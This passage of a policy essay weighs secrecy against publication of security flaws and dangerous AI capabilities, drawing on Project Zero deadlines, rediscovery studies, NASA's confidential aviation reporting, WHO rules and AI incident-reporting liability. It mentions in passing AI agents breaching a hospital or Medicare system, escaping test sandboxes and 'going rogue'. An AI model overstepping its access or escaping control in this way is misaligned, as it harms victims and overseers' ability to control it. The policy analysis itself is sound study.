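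The model treats all weeks of exposure alike, which makes full publication look better than it should. Publication tells every gang about a flaw that only one may have known about otherwise. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Eric Rescorla) traces the life of a flaw and distinguishes private exploitation by a few people from public exploitation by many. With *r* at 0.05, silence is better than full publication if a week of public exploitation does at least a quarter more damage than a week of private exploitation, and it could easily do far more.

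The model also errs in the other direction, because it leaves out what people can do before a fix arrives. According to EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (2026), flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on, led some operators in Europe and elsewhere to take their sites offline from 21 October 2026. This precaution is expensive, but people can take it only if they know about the danger.

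### When nobody can fix it

If there is no fix, full publication no longer has a case based on reducing exposure, because attackers know about the flaw from the first day and keep the advantage indefinitely. Silence only delays the start of exposure, by an average of 1/*r* weeks, which is 20 weeks if *r* is 0.05 and nearly two years if *r* is 0.01. A notice shortens the 20-week delay to about 12 weeks without speeding up repair. Over the first year, with *r* at 0.05, exposure totals about 33 weeks under silence, 40 after a notice and 52 after full publication.

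When there is no fix, secrecy delays the danger, and the value of the delay depends on how people use the time. If a model can help design a virus, vaccine developers could prepare and firms that sell DNA could improve their screening. If everyone who knows the secret does nothing, the delay still has some value, but the world will be no better prepared when the danger comes.

For a capability finding, *r* also means something different. Attackers usually gain the capability by stealing a model that has it, getting round a released model's safeguards or waiting for another developer to release something similar, rather than by studying a program. Their chance of success may therefore stay close to zero for months and then jump when anyone can download a comparable model. If officials can see that release coming, it gives them a natural deadline for publishing, because afterwards secrecy protects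 hardly anyone and people still need the warning.

### Do companies fix published flaws faster?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested whether publicising a software flaw speeds up its repair. They combined records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that passes reports of flaws to software makers. Once a flaw was public, a company that hadn't yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

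Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses data for 2001 to 2003 released by earlier researchers and finds a smaller effect than they did. In the raw data, public flaws took longer to patch than private ones, probably because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and companies fixed those first. After allowing for severity and other differences, the reanalysis estimates that patches took about 35% longer when the report was private. The gap was around 90% for minor flaws but only 13% for severe ones. A revised version put the average at 63%. Neither version fits the data well, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

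The effect on severe flaws matters most here, because nobody proposes that governments announce trivial ones. Arora and colleagues found that companies responded faster to severe flaws anyway, so publicity may make less difference for them.

Both analyses suggest that a fix after full publication would take longer than the six weeks in the table. If a fix takes 20 weeks under silence, a repair rate two and a half times as high implies about eight weeks, and Shape of Code's averages imply 12 to 15. With any of these repair times, silence would lead to less exposure than full publication, even at an *r* of 0.05. The benefit of a notice depends less on a fast repair. If a notice cut the repair time only from 20 weeks to 16, exposure would still fall slightly, from 7.4 weeks to 7.0.

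*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Hao Xu, models a public body that sets how long a software flaw stays secret and a maker that then decides when to release a patch. In the model, the maker tends to patch later than would be best for society because its customers suffer much of the damage from an attack. The public body can push the maker to patch sooner by shortening the period of secrecy.

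### What attackers do after publication

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used 2.4 billion alerts from the intrusion detection systems of 960 firms to compare attacks on security flaws published immediately with attacks on flaws first reported privately. After immediate publication, attacks began sooner, spread faster and targeted more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. An earlier paper on 960 clients of a security company, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found a slight fall in the total.

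The total didn't rise, because the attacks also ended sooner. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra infer that publication also prompted defenders to act, so attackers gave up on the flaw earlier. They say their results measure a trade-off and don't show that private reporting is best. That seems fair, although people chose which flaws to publish immediately, and those flaws may have differed from the others in ways the alerts don't show.

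The same number of attacks can do different amounts of harm. A wave of attacks in the first week hits everyone who is slow to respond, likely small clinics and schools rather than banks. Ransbotham and Mitra make a similar point about poorer and less sophisticated groups. They also found that immediate publication had a larger effect when people were reporting many other flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff.

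### How often do attackers find the same flaw?

The case for silence depends on *r*, and two studies from 2017 give quite different estimates of it. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examines a private collection of more than 200 exploits, which are tools for attacking a particular flaw. The flaws were zero-days when the collection's owners got them, meaning that the software's makers didn't know about them. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint conference presentation by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, gives the resulting rate of rediscovery as 5.7% a year and the average life of a zero-day as 6.9 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, which examines what the study means for governments that keep flaws secret for spying, puts the risk of rediscovery in the first 90 days below 1%.

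In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two people independently reported the same flaw to a software project. Their sample had 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, but it ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, to 21.9% for Android. For Android and the Chrome browser, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Herr, Schneier and Morris first published higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, but corrected them after finding that some of the duplicates were automatic or came from the same person.

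Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Attackers who buy exploits or build their own tend to keep the ones that others are unlikely to find, while people who report flaws in Chrome are often searching the same code at the same time for the same rewards. Lawfare also points out that Ablon and Bogart's RAND study measured how often flaws became public. Critics of secrecy care more about how often a foreign spy agency finds a flaw and tells nobody. Criminals don't report the flaws they find either, so Herr and colleagues think their own figures are probably too low.

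The RAND figure corresponds to an *r* of about 0.001 in the model. The first-month figures give about 0.016 for Chrome and 0.034 for Android, and rediscovery slowed after that. All are below the break-even point of 0.038, so by 2017 standards, silence for 20 weeks usually beat immediate full publication, and the table's 0.05 would have been pessimistic. A notice that halved the repair time and gave attackers only a small hint would still have been better than silence.

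### Project Zero and its deadlines

Coordinated disclosure is meant to combine the benefits of secrecy and pressure. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has one of the best-documented policies (Project Zero, 2019), which it kept updating until 2025. The team sends the software's maker a detailed report and a 90-day deadline. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have time to install the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them at the deadline. The maker can get an extension if it commits to releasing a fix within 14 days after the deadline. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days.

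Google's Project Zero adopted deadlines because its researchers had let makers decide when to publish for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months or never came. Of 1,927 flaws that Project Zero reported between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during a two-week extension. Only 60 became public without a fix. There was no comparison group, and some makers may have put Google's reports ahead of equally serious ones from less famous researchers. Still, the number of fixes that arrived during the extension suggests that the deadline had a strong effect.

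Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw adds little to the danger users face in the short term. Its reports usually cover one flaw in the chain an attack needs, and any group able to build the rest of the chain could probably have found another way in. This argument was reasonable when building an attack took scarce human skill.

In July 2025 Project Zero announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would publish the maker's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no details of the flaw (Willis, 2025). The purpose was to help companies that build other companies' code into their own products. A phone maker, for instance, may not learn of a chip supplier's fix until long after it exists. A typical entry on Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page shows that the team reported a flaw in Apple's "Image Frameworks" on 30 October 2026,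 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

Willis wrote that the notice wouldn't help attackers because it was "an alert, not a blueprint". The security expert Bruce Schneier was less sure, and said in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had mixed feelings.

Governments could treat dangerous AI capabilities in a similar way. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a coordinator in the US government collect reports of such capabilities and pass the important ones to "defenders", such as agencies responsible for a particular risk. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out. In one example, a company finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and AI developers use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

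The proposal is sensible, but Project Zero's history suggests adding a deadline, because defenders given as much time as possible may use all of it. Project Zero also refuses by default to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A government coordinator can't copy that rule exactly, because a software flaw usually has one maker who can fix it, while thousands of organisations may need to prepare for a new hacking capability. The case for withholding the information from everyone else weakens as more organisations receive it.

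### How AI shortened the intervals

By late 2026, AI had made the old estimates of *r* too low and the old deadlines too long. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote that Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. Attackers have similar tools, so they are more likely to find the same flaw. They can also work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that Silvanovich recommends assuming it takes no time. The 30-day delay between a fix and the publication of details had therefore stopped protecting anyone, and she warned that it could create "a false sense of secrecy".

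Project Zero responded by shortening its 90-day deadline to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. Anthropic, which uses its models to look for flaws in other people's software, is moving faster. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the change takes effect in 2027 and that Anthropic made it because it thinks others are now more likely to find the same flaws.

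The model supports shorter deadlines. With *r* at 0.05, a flaw that stays secret and unfixed for 90 days has an expected exposure of 3.4 weeks. If its maker fixes it in 30 days, the expected exposure falls by roughly seven-eighths, to about three days. This benefit depends on the maker meeting the deadline, which may be difficult when security teams face several times as many reports as before. Ransbotham and Mitra's finding about busy periods suggests that attackers will exploit any backlog.

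AI has also weakened the case for early notice. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy describes using his own AI agents to find an unpublished flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could have exploited it well before the patch was public. If a rumour is enough to find a flaw, a notice that names one component of one product may give attackers too much information.

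In the model, a notice that cuts the repair time from 20 weeks to ten becomes worse than full publication once *r* reaches about 0.22, and worse than silence at about 0.37. An agent that could find most flaws within a week or two of a hint would exceed both values. This is one person's experience with one flaw, and open-source code is unusually easy for outsiders to search, but it is still a reason to keep notices vague about a flaw's location until it is fixed.

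Most notices about AI warning signs can be vague in this way and still be useful. "A new model can find serious flaws in common software" gives an attacker's agent almost nothing to search for, but it gives a hospital reason to speed up its updates. The Medicare announcement identified one server, so the flaw had to be fixed first. After that, the announcement gave attackers little they could use, because a flaw in a single website is gone once its owner fixes it. When millions of people have to update a product themselves, the patch reveals the flaw anyway, and staying silent after its release mostly keeps slow users from learning why they should hurry.

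### Does a warning speed up rivals?

Competing companies and hostile governments could use a warning about an AI capability to build the same capability themselves. Bostrom mentions nuclear weapons, where showing that a bomb works can encourage others to try because they know they won't be wasting their money. After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin quickly made the Soviet bomb project a top priority. Soviet scientists still needed to know how to build a bomb, and spies had already supplied much of that information.

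Secrecy can alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Bostrom notes that an adversary who sees someone hiding an idea may infer that it's valuable. Secrecy can also keep information from a country's own people after a foreign government has stolen it. Soviet intelligence knew a great deal about the bomb before Harry Truman did, because he learned the details only after becoming president.

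A closer example comes from AI, although it concerns a product rather than a warning. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning and disclosed little about the method except that more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more thinking time improved the results. About ten weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model, and in January 2025 it released one that anyone could download. DeepSeek had probably started before o1 came out, because ten weeks is so short, but o1 must have made the company more confident that the approach would work.

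A government warning would usually tell rivals less than a released model does. DeepSeek's staff could use o1 and study its answers, but a one-paragraph notice about an unreleased model gives them nothing to test. AI companies also announce their best results themselves to attract customers and investors, so rivals rarely need a government to tell them what is possible. The exception is a surprising result that reveals a new research direction. If one company found an unexpectedly cheap way to train a very capable model, even a hint about the method could save its competitors months. Officials should leave out the method, which they can usually do without weakening the warning.

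Bostrom separates the risk of strengthening an enemy from the risk of strengthening a competitor. In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire similarly distinguishes between secrets that protect people from attack and secrets that help a firm compete. If a warning lets one American company catch up with another, the company that was ahead loses money, but the public may not lose anything. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment were mainly commercial. A company might still be right that helping competitors would make the AI race more dangerous, but it has an incentive to believe so, and officials shouldn't accept the argument without evidence.

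Hostile states are a more serious concern. If a government announces that one of its companies has a model that can break into well-defended networks, other states may try harder to steal the model or build their own. Omitting the company's name helps only a little, because so few companies could have such a model. A delay of some weeks while the company tightens its security seems reasonable, but a much longer one is harder to justify, since a state with a competent spy agency will have been watching these companies for years.

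Bostrom also raises the possibility that secrets about military technology leak faster as the gap between the leading country and its enemies grows. If so, a country that races ahead may only help its enemies develop more destructive weapons too. The argument is speculative, but if it's right, a government worried about helping hostile states should consider how fast its companies are advancing as well as what it publishes.

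Rivals can also use warnings to become safer. For example, OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. If OpenAI had not told its competitors about the breach, Anthropic might have continued running tests with an open internet connection.

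## The case for reporting in confidence

A government can warn the public only about dangers it has heard of, and it hears about most AI incidents from the companies involved. A company that reports an incident risks fines, lawsuits and bad press. If officials promise to keep its reports confidential, it may report more incidents, and report them sooner and more frankly. The government would then tell the public less but might protect people better, because it would know more.

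This candour argument is strongest for near misses, such as a sandbox with an open internet connection that the agent never uses. Nobody outside the company will find out about the connection unless someone inside mentions it, whereas a hospital may notice if an agent breaks into its network. A law can require companies to report near misses, but officials would struggle to catch a company that didn't.

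Companies also write more frankly for a small audience. Anthropic included its central estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research only in the private version of its August risk report. Aviation has much more evidence on whether confidentiality makes people candid, because pilots have been reporting their own mistakes in confidence for fifty years.

### How pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

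The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised to waive penalties for people who used it. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

A pilot who has strayed into restricted airspace, for example, fills in a form and sends it to NASA. Staff first check whether the form describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they pass it to the authorities with the pilot's name. Otherwise, an analyst may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then detaches the strip with the pilot's name, stamps it with the date and returns it as a receipt. It keeps no copy of the strip and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.

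The pilot gets two kinds of legal protection, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. Lawyers call this use immunity. The FAA will also waive the penalty if it learns of the violation from another source, such as a controller who saw it on radar. This waiver has four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
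- It involved no crime or accident and didn't show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Even then, the FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rules.

NASA publishes much of what it learns. Anyone can search a database of anonymised accounts or read a monthly newsletter of excerpts. NASA has also sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. Controllers had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet, but the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report, so NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

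The public can therefore read about what went wrong without learning who did it. The accounts are limited as evidence because people choose which mistakes to report. NASA also doesn't verify the accounts, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns.

### Does confidentiality produce the reports?

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and now generally gets over 10,000 a month. These figures show that people use the system, but not whether they do so because it is confidential. The best evidence comes from three occasions when the rules changed.

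The first was an FAA programme on near misses between aircraft, which ran from 1968 to 1971. It offered immunity, but the FAA withdrew the offer after about a year. Reports fell so sharply that the FAA abandoned the programme.

The second was NASA's takeover in 1976, when the number of reports rose about tenfold. The FAA's own programme had already offered to waive penalties, so leniency can't explain the rise. Pilots seem to have cared more about who would read their reports. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA has since acknowledged that its enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the system. But the FAA had also persuaded pilots' and controllers' organisations to recommend the new system, which probably helped.

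Eisenbraun takes both figures from testimony to Congress in 1979 by people who were defending immunity against Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, who wanted to abolish it and keep only the anonymity. Bond said that immunity had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing," he argued, "and freedom from accountability is quite another." John Burton, the congressman who chaired the hearings, replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA hadn't checked with NASA in time.

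The third change was a compromise. Until then, one report had protected everyone involved in an incident. From July 1979 it protected only the person who filed it, and only for a first violation. Pilots' groups had warned that weaker immunity would damage the system, but reporting kept growing. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes a rise from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. Some of that growth may be misleading, because the new rule gave each member of a crew a reason to file separately.

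Reynard, who directed ASRS, concludes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that such a system could conceivably work without the waiver of penalties but not without use immunity. This fits the history, in which narrowing the waiver did no obvious harm and keeping the reports away from the enforcement agency seems to have helped a great deal. But none of these changes was a controlled experiment, and Reynard admits that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented.

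Aviation also keeps less secret than AI companies might want. It withholds names but not events, and confidentiality doesn't extend to accidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates in public. If AI followed the same rule, a sandbox with an unused internet connection would be reported in confidence, but the Medicare breach would be investigated in public.

### Reports that nobody acted on

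On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Flying magazine reports that helicopters and commercial planes had more than 15,000 near misses at that airport between October 2021 and December 2024.

NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but didn't analyse it well enough or act in time. The FAA also failed to act on recommendations from local controllers. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters, including FlightGlobal, that her investigators took their data from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time".

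So people had reported the danger, but the responsible agency didn't respond. A published monthly count of near misses might have helped, particularly at an airport that members of Congress use regularly.

ASRS couldn't have forced the FAA to act either. Connell writes in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS doesn't monitor or demand corrective action because it must stay neutral to keep people's trust. A confidential system for AI would have the same weakness, so someone else would have to check whether officials acted on the reports. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an essay by a pilot who once reported himself to ASRS after mishearing a controller, argues that an AI reporting system will succeed only if confidential reports lead to public lessons.

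### AI companies are not pilots

The analogy with aviation is weaker when the reporter is a company. A pilot who reports a mistake may fear losing their livelihood and has a personal interest in preventing the next crash. An AI company has lawyers to protect it, and its next incident may harm strangers. Anonymity also works badly for companies, because only a handful of developers could have filed a report about an unreleased frontier model, while hundreds of thousands of people fly planes.

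It would work better for the companies' employees. An OpenAI employee who knew about the German wiki, for example, could have reported it to an independent body, which could have removed the employee's name and kept the company's. ASRS itself isn't meant for such reports. NASA (2017) states in its slides that the system is for learning, not for whistleblowing or enforcement. AI may need both kinds of system, and keeping them separate would probably be wise, since executives won't encourage staff to use a channel they expect to lead to prosecutions.

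An AI regulator would also have less need to rely on volunteers, since it could inspect the logs of five or six companies, whereas the FAA can't watch every cockpit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studies reporting in nine safety-critical industries, considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Reynard thought mandatory reports tended to be more numerous but more superficial. A regulator could reasonably require reports of break-ins and invite frank accounts of near misses.

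### What countries tell the WHO

Governments themselves are reluctant to report outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries. A country that reports one can lose tourists and exports within days. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that these countries were punishing it for being good at genetic sequencing.

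Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. The country must report any event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. This threshold is much lower than California's for AI incidents because it doesn't require that anyone has died. Countries might not have accepted such a low threshold if the WHO had to publish every report it received.

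The WHO uses a report first to check the facts and offer help. It generally can't share the report with other countries unless the reporting country agrees or one of four conditions applies:

- The WHO has declared an international emergency.
- It has confirmed that the disease has spread internationally.
- Efforts to stop the spread look likely to fail.
- Countries need to take measures affecting travel or trade immediately.

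The WHO must then consult the reporting country, but it doesn't need the country's consent, even to publish. Once it has told other governments, it may also tell the public, but only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

The regulations also give countries less reason to stay silent. The WHO can use news reports, rumours and tips from scientists, and ask the country to verify them. The country has 24 hours to give a first reply. If it refuses the WHO's help and the risk is large enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments. AI laws could copy this fairly easily. A company would have more reason to report an escaped agent if the regulator could act on a tip from a victim or an employee and tell others when the company didn't cooperate.

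COVID-19 showed the limits of this arrangement. The WHO's office in China learned of the Wuhan pneumonia on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked for details the next day, and Chinese officials provided them on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. The WHO informed governments and published a notice on 5 January. The notice repeated the Chinese investigators' preliminary finding of no significant spread between people, although Ai Fen's hospital had spent nearly a week warning its staff to keep quiet.

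Confidentiality therefore delayed the news by only a few days, but the WHO was publishing what one government had told it. In June 2020 the Associated Press reported on recordings in which WHO officials complained privately that China wasn't sharing enough data. In public they praised China, partly to keep the information coming. METR and government testers face a similar temptation to praise an AI company in public when they depend on its goodwill.

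Countries amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, such as the United States. The amendments added a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", required each country to have an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and promised fairer access to medical products. They left the WHO's power to publish largely unchanged. In 2022 the United States had proposed that if a country didn't accept the WHO's offer of help within 48 hours, the WHO would have to share what it knew immediately. Governments didn't adopt that deadline, so the amendments did little about the problem that the outbreak in Wuhan had exposed.

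### What governments do with secret software flaws

A spy agency may have a use for the secrets it receives, whereas NASA and the WHO have little use for theirs. If a program's maker doesn't know about a flaw, the agency can use the flaw to break into foreign computers, but only while the program's ordinary users remain vulnerable too.

The US government weighs these interests through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. When an agency finds a security flaw that a product's maker doesn't know about, it submits the flaw to a board of officials from intelligence, defence and civilian departments. To decide whether to tell the maker, they consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it is for spying. If they keep the flaw secret, they reconsider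 the decision every year.

The charter is a decent example of second-order publicity, since anyone can read and criticise the rules. But it has exceptions, including for flaws the government obtained under agreements restricting disclosure, and the NSA runs the secretariat. The government has also said how many flaws it disclosed in 2023 (39), but not how many it kept secret.

EternalBlue shows what can happen when a government keeps a software flaw secret. It was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft. The agency warned the company after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole NSA tools, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The group published EternalBlue in April. In May somebody used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's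 files and demanded payment. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts.

The NSA's late warning helped, because people who had installed the patch were safe. If the agency had told Microsoft years earlier, far more computers would have had the patch by 2017. The case shows that studies of how often researchers independently find the same flaw can understate the risk of secrecy, because they leave out theft. Other people will try harder to steal a government's collection of secrets the more useful it is.

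Since September 2021, China has required makers of software and network equipment to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, often before a fix exists. The rules also restrict what researchers can publish or share abroad. In late 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told the volunteers who maintain it. That was the right thing to do, because they could write the fix, but the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for not informing it promptly.

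Analysts have traced how these reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian spy agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more unknown flaws. This evidence is circumstantial, but a company that complies with the rule cannot prevent state hackers from using the flaws it reports.

The European Union adopted a milder duty in its Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. Makers of digital products must report severe security incidents, but they must report a flaw only if they learn that attackers are already exploiting it. They use a shared platform to send a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72.

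In 2023 more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against the draft. They feared that dozens of government bodies would gain access to an up-to-date store of unpatched flaws, which hackers would try to steal and governments could use for spying. The final law partly addresses these fears by letting the national team delay sharing a report for security reasons. The law limits the store to flaws that some attackers already know about, although a report could still help other attackers.

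The European law also requires the maker to inform affected users, and if it fails to do so in time, the national team can tell them. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois contain no such duty. Under a rule like Europe's, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach as well as its own regulator, and the regulator could have told the agency itself during the four weeks when OpenAI said nothing.

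### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

These cases are directly relevant to the clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues propose for dangerous AI capabilities. They want Congress to create a government coordinator to run it, using both mandatory and voluntary reports. In one of their examples, a free biological design tool becomes noticeably better at helping people design pathogens. Nobody can quickly fix this problem, so the coordinator would help the government follow the tool's progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

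The proposal depends on a clear definition of a dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues warn that if the definition is vague, companies may flood the coordinator with trivial reports to avoid liability for omissions. Companies may also withhold important reports for fear that a safe harbour would not cover them.

In July 2026 the White House launched a narrower clearinghouse, which helps government and industry use AI to find and patch software flaws (Law360, *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*). It brings AI developers together with providers of essential services (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). This should help hospitals and power companies, but a software flaw found by an AI model is different from evidence that the model itself is dangerous. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind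 closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of a new federal process for advanced AI remained confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether that process covers such evidence.

A coordinator for dangerous capabilities would hold information even more tempting to intruders than a list of flaws, so it would be safest holding as little as possible. It would need to know that a model can help design a virus, how sure the testers are and who should prepare. It wouldn't usually need the prompts that produced the design, which could stay with the developer. An intruder who copied the coordinator's files would then learn which models to target but not which prompts to use.

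Which agency receives the reports also matters. The NSA helped to write the federal guidance on control incidents, and a senior Department of War official has been designing the process for reporting them. Both have expertise, but if a company reported that its unreleased model could break into well-defended networks, they might see the model as a weapon as well as a danger, and so have a reason to keep the finding secret. A civilian body with no hacking mission would be a better first recipient, and could ask the NSA for help when needed. Companies abroad may not trust an agency that could use their reports to spy, just as pilots didn't trust the FAA with their reports because it could punish them.

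### Washington reconsiders liability

In 2026 the Trump administration moved from threatening AI companies to offering them protection. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI developers "liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). A month later, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) still described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce safety. The White House's Super Intelligence Force also warned developers in October that they had to report and deal with incidents or face unspecified consequences.

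On 12 November the same task force advised federal agencies to relax their cybersecurity liability policies for at least the next 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. An official who asked not to be named said that the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be outdated and discouraging companies from sharing critical information. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting, calls the advice a reversal.

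There is a good argument for the change. Days after leading AI companies signed the White House's voluntary accord in September, the Federal Trade Commission signalled that it might take legal action against AI companies over product safety. That gave a company that found an embarrassing incident in its logs a reason to consult a lawyer before telling the government.

Bessent's argument is still a good one. A company that expects to pay for the damage its agents do has a reason to seal its test environments. It has less reason to do so if it can escape all liability by reporting afterwards. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes the advice as encouraging regulators not to punish companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. That would go much further than preventing companies' own reports from being used against them.

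The conditions on the FAA's waiver show how to avoid this. A similar waiver for AI companies could excuse a company that promptly reports a misconfigured test, but not one that ignores the same misconfiguration after two warnings or waits a month to tell a victim.

By December the administration was preparing a presidential memo on the subject. 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, cites a Bloomberg report that the memo would direct agencies to review their policies and, within 12 months, limit liability for people and companies that voluntarily report flaws and incidents to repair or prevent harm. The protection would cover incidents that no law requires them to disclose. An official said companies would remain responsible for cleaning up and preventing a repeat. This is better than a general pardon because the victim of a break-in could still hold someone responsible.

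The memo would have limited reach, however, because agencies can restrain their own enforcement but generally can't stop a state attorney general, a foreign regulator or an injured customer from suing. A 2015 federal law already protects companies that share information about cyber threats with the government in the approved way, but it lapsed for a time in 2025, and Congress had extended it only until 11 December 2026. A company deciding whether to report a warning sign will want protection that outlasts any resulting lawsuit.

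GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports, and a pilot would be a sensible way to test whether they do. Officials could publish how many reports they received each quarter before and after the safe harbour began, how soon companies reported, and how many cases were new to the government. If companies reported only incidents that were about to become public anyway, the safe harbour would have achieved very little.

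### Does candour need secrecy?

A company that doesn't want to report an incident may have several fears, and most can be addressed while still informing the public.

| What the reporter fears | Remedy that allows publicity | Where the remedy falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment by a regulator | Use immunity, with a waiver for honest mistakes | May not bind other regulators |
| Lawsuits | A rule keeping the report out of court | Victims can still find other evidence |
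| Helping attackers | A delay, or a notice without details | Some dangers have no fix |
| Helping rivals | Redacting the technical method | The result itself may be a clue |
| Embarrassment | Hiding employees' names | The company is still embarrassed |

Aviation already combines publicity with legal protection. The NTSB publishes detailed accident reports that name the airline, but federal law bars people from using them as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Families can still sue, using facts they establish in other ways. An AI law could treat public reports on control incidents the same way.

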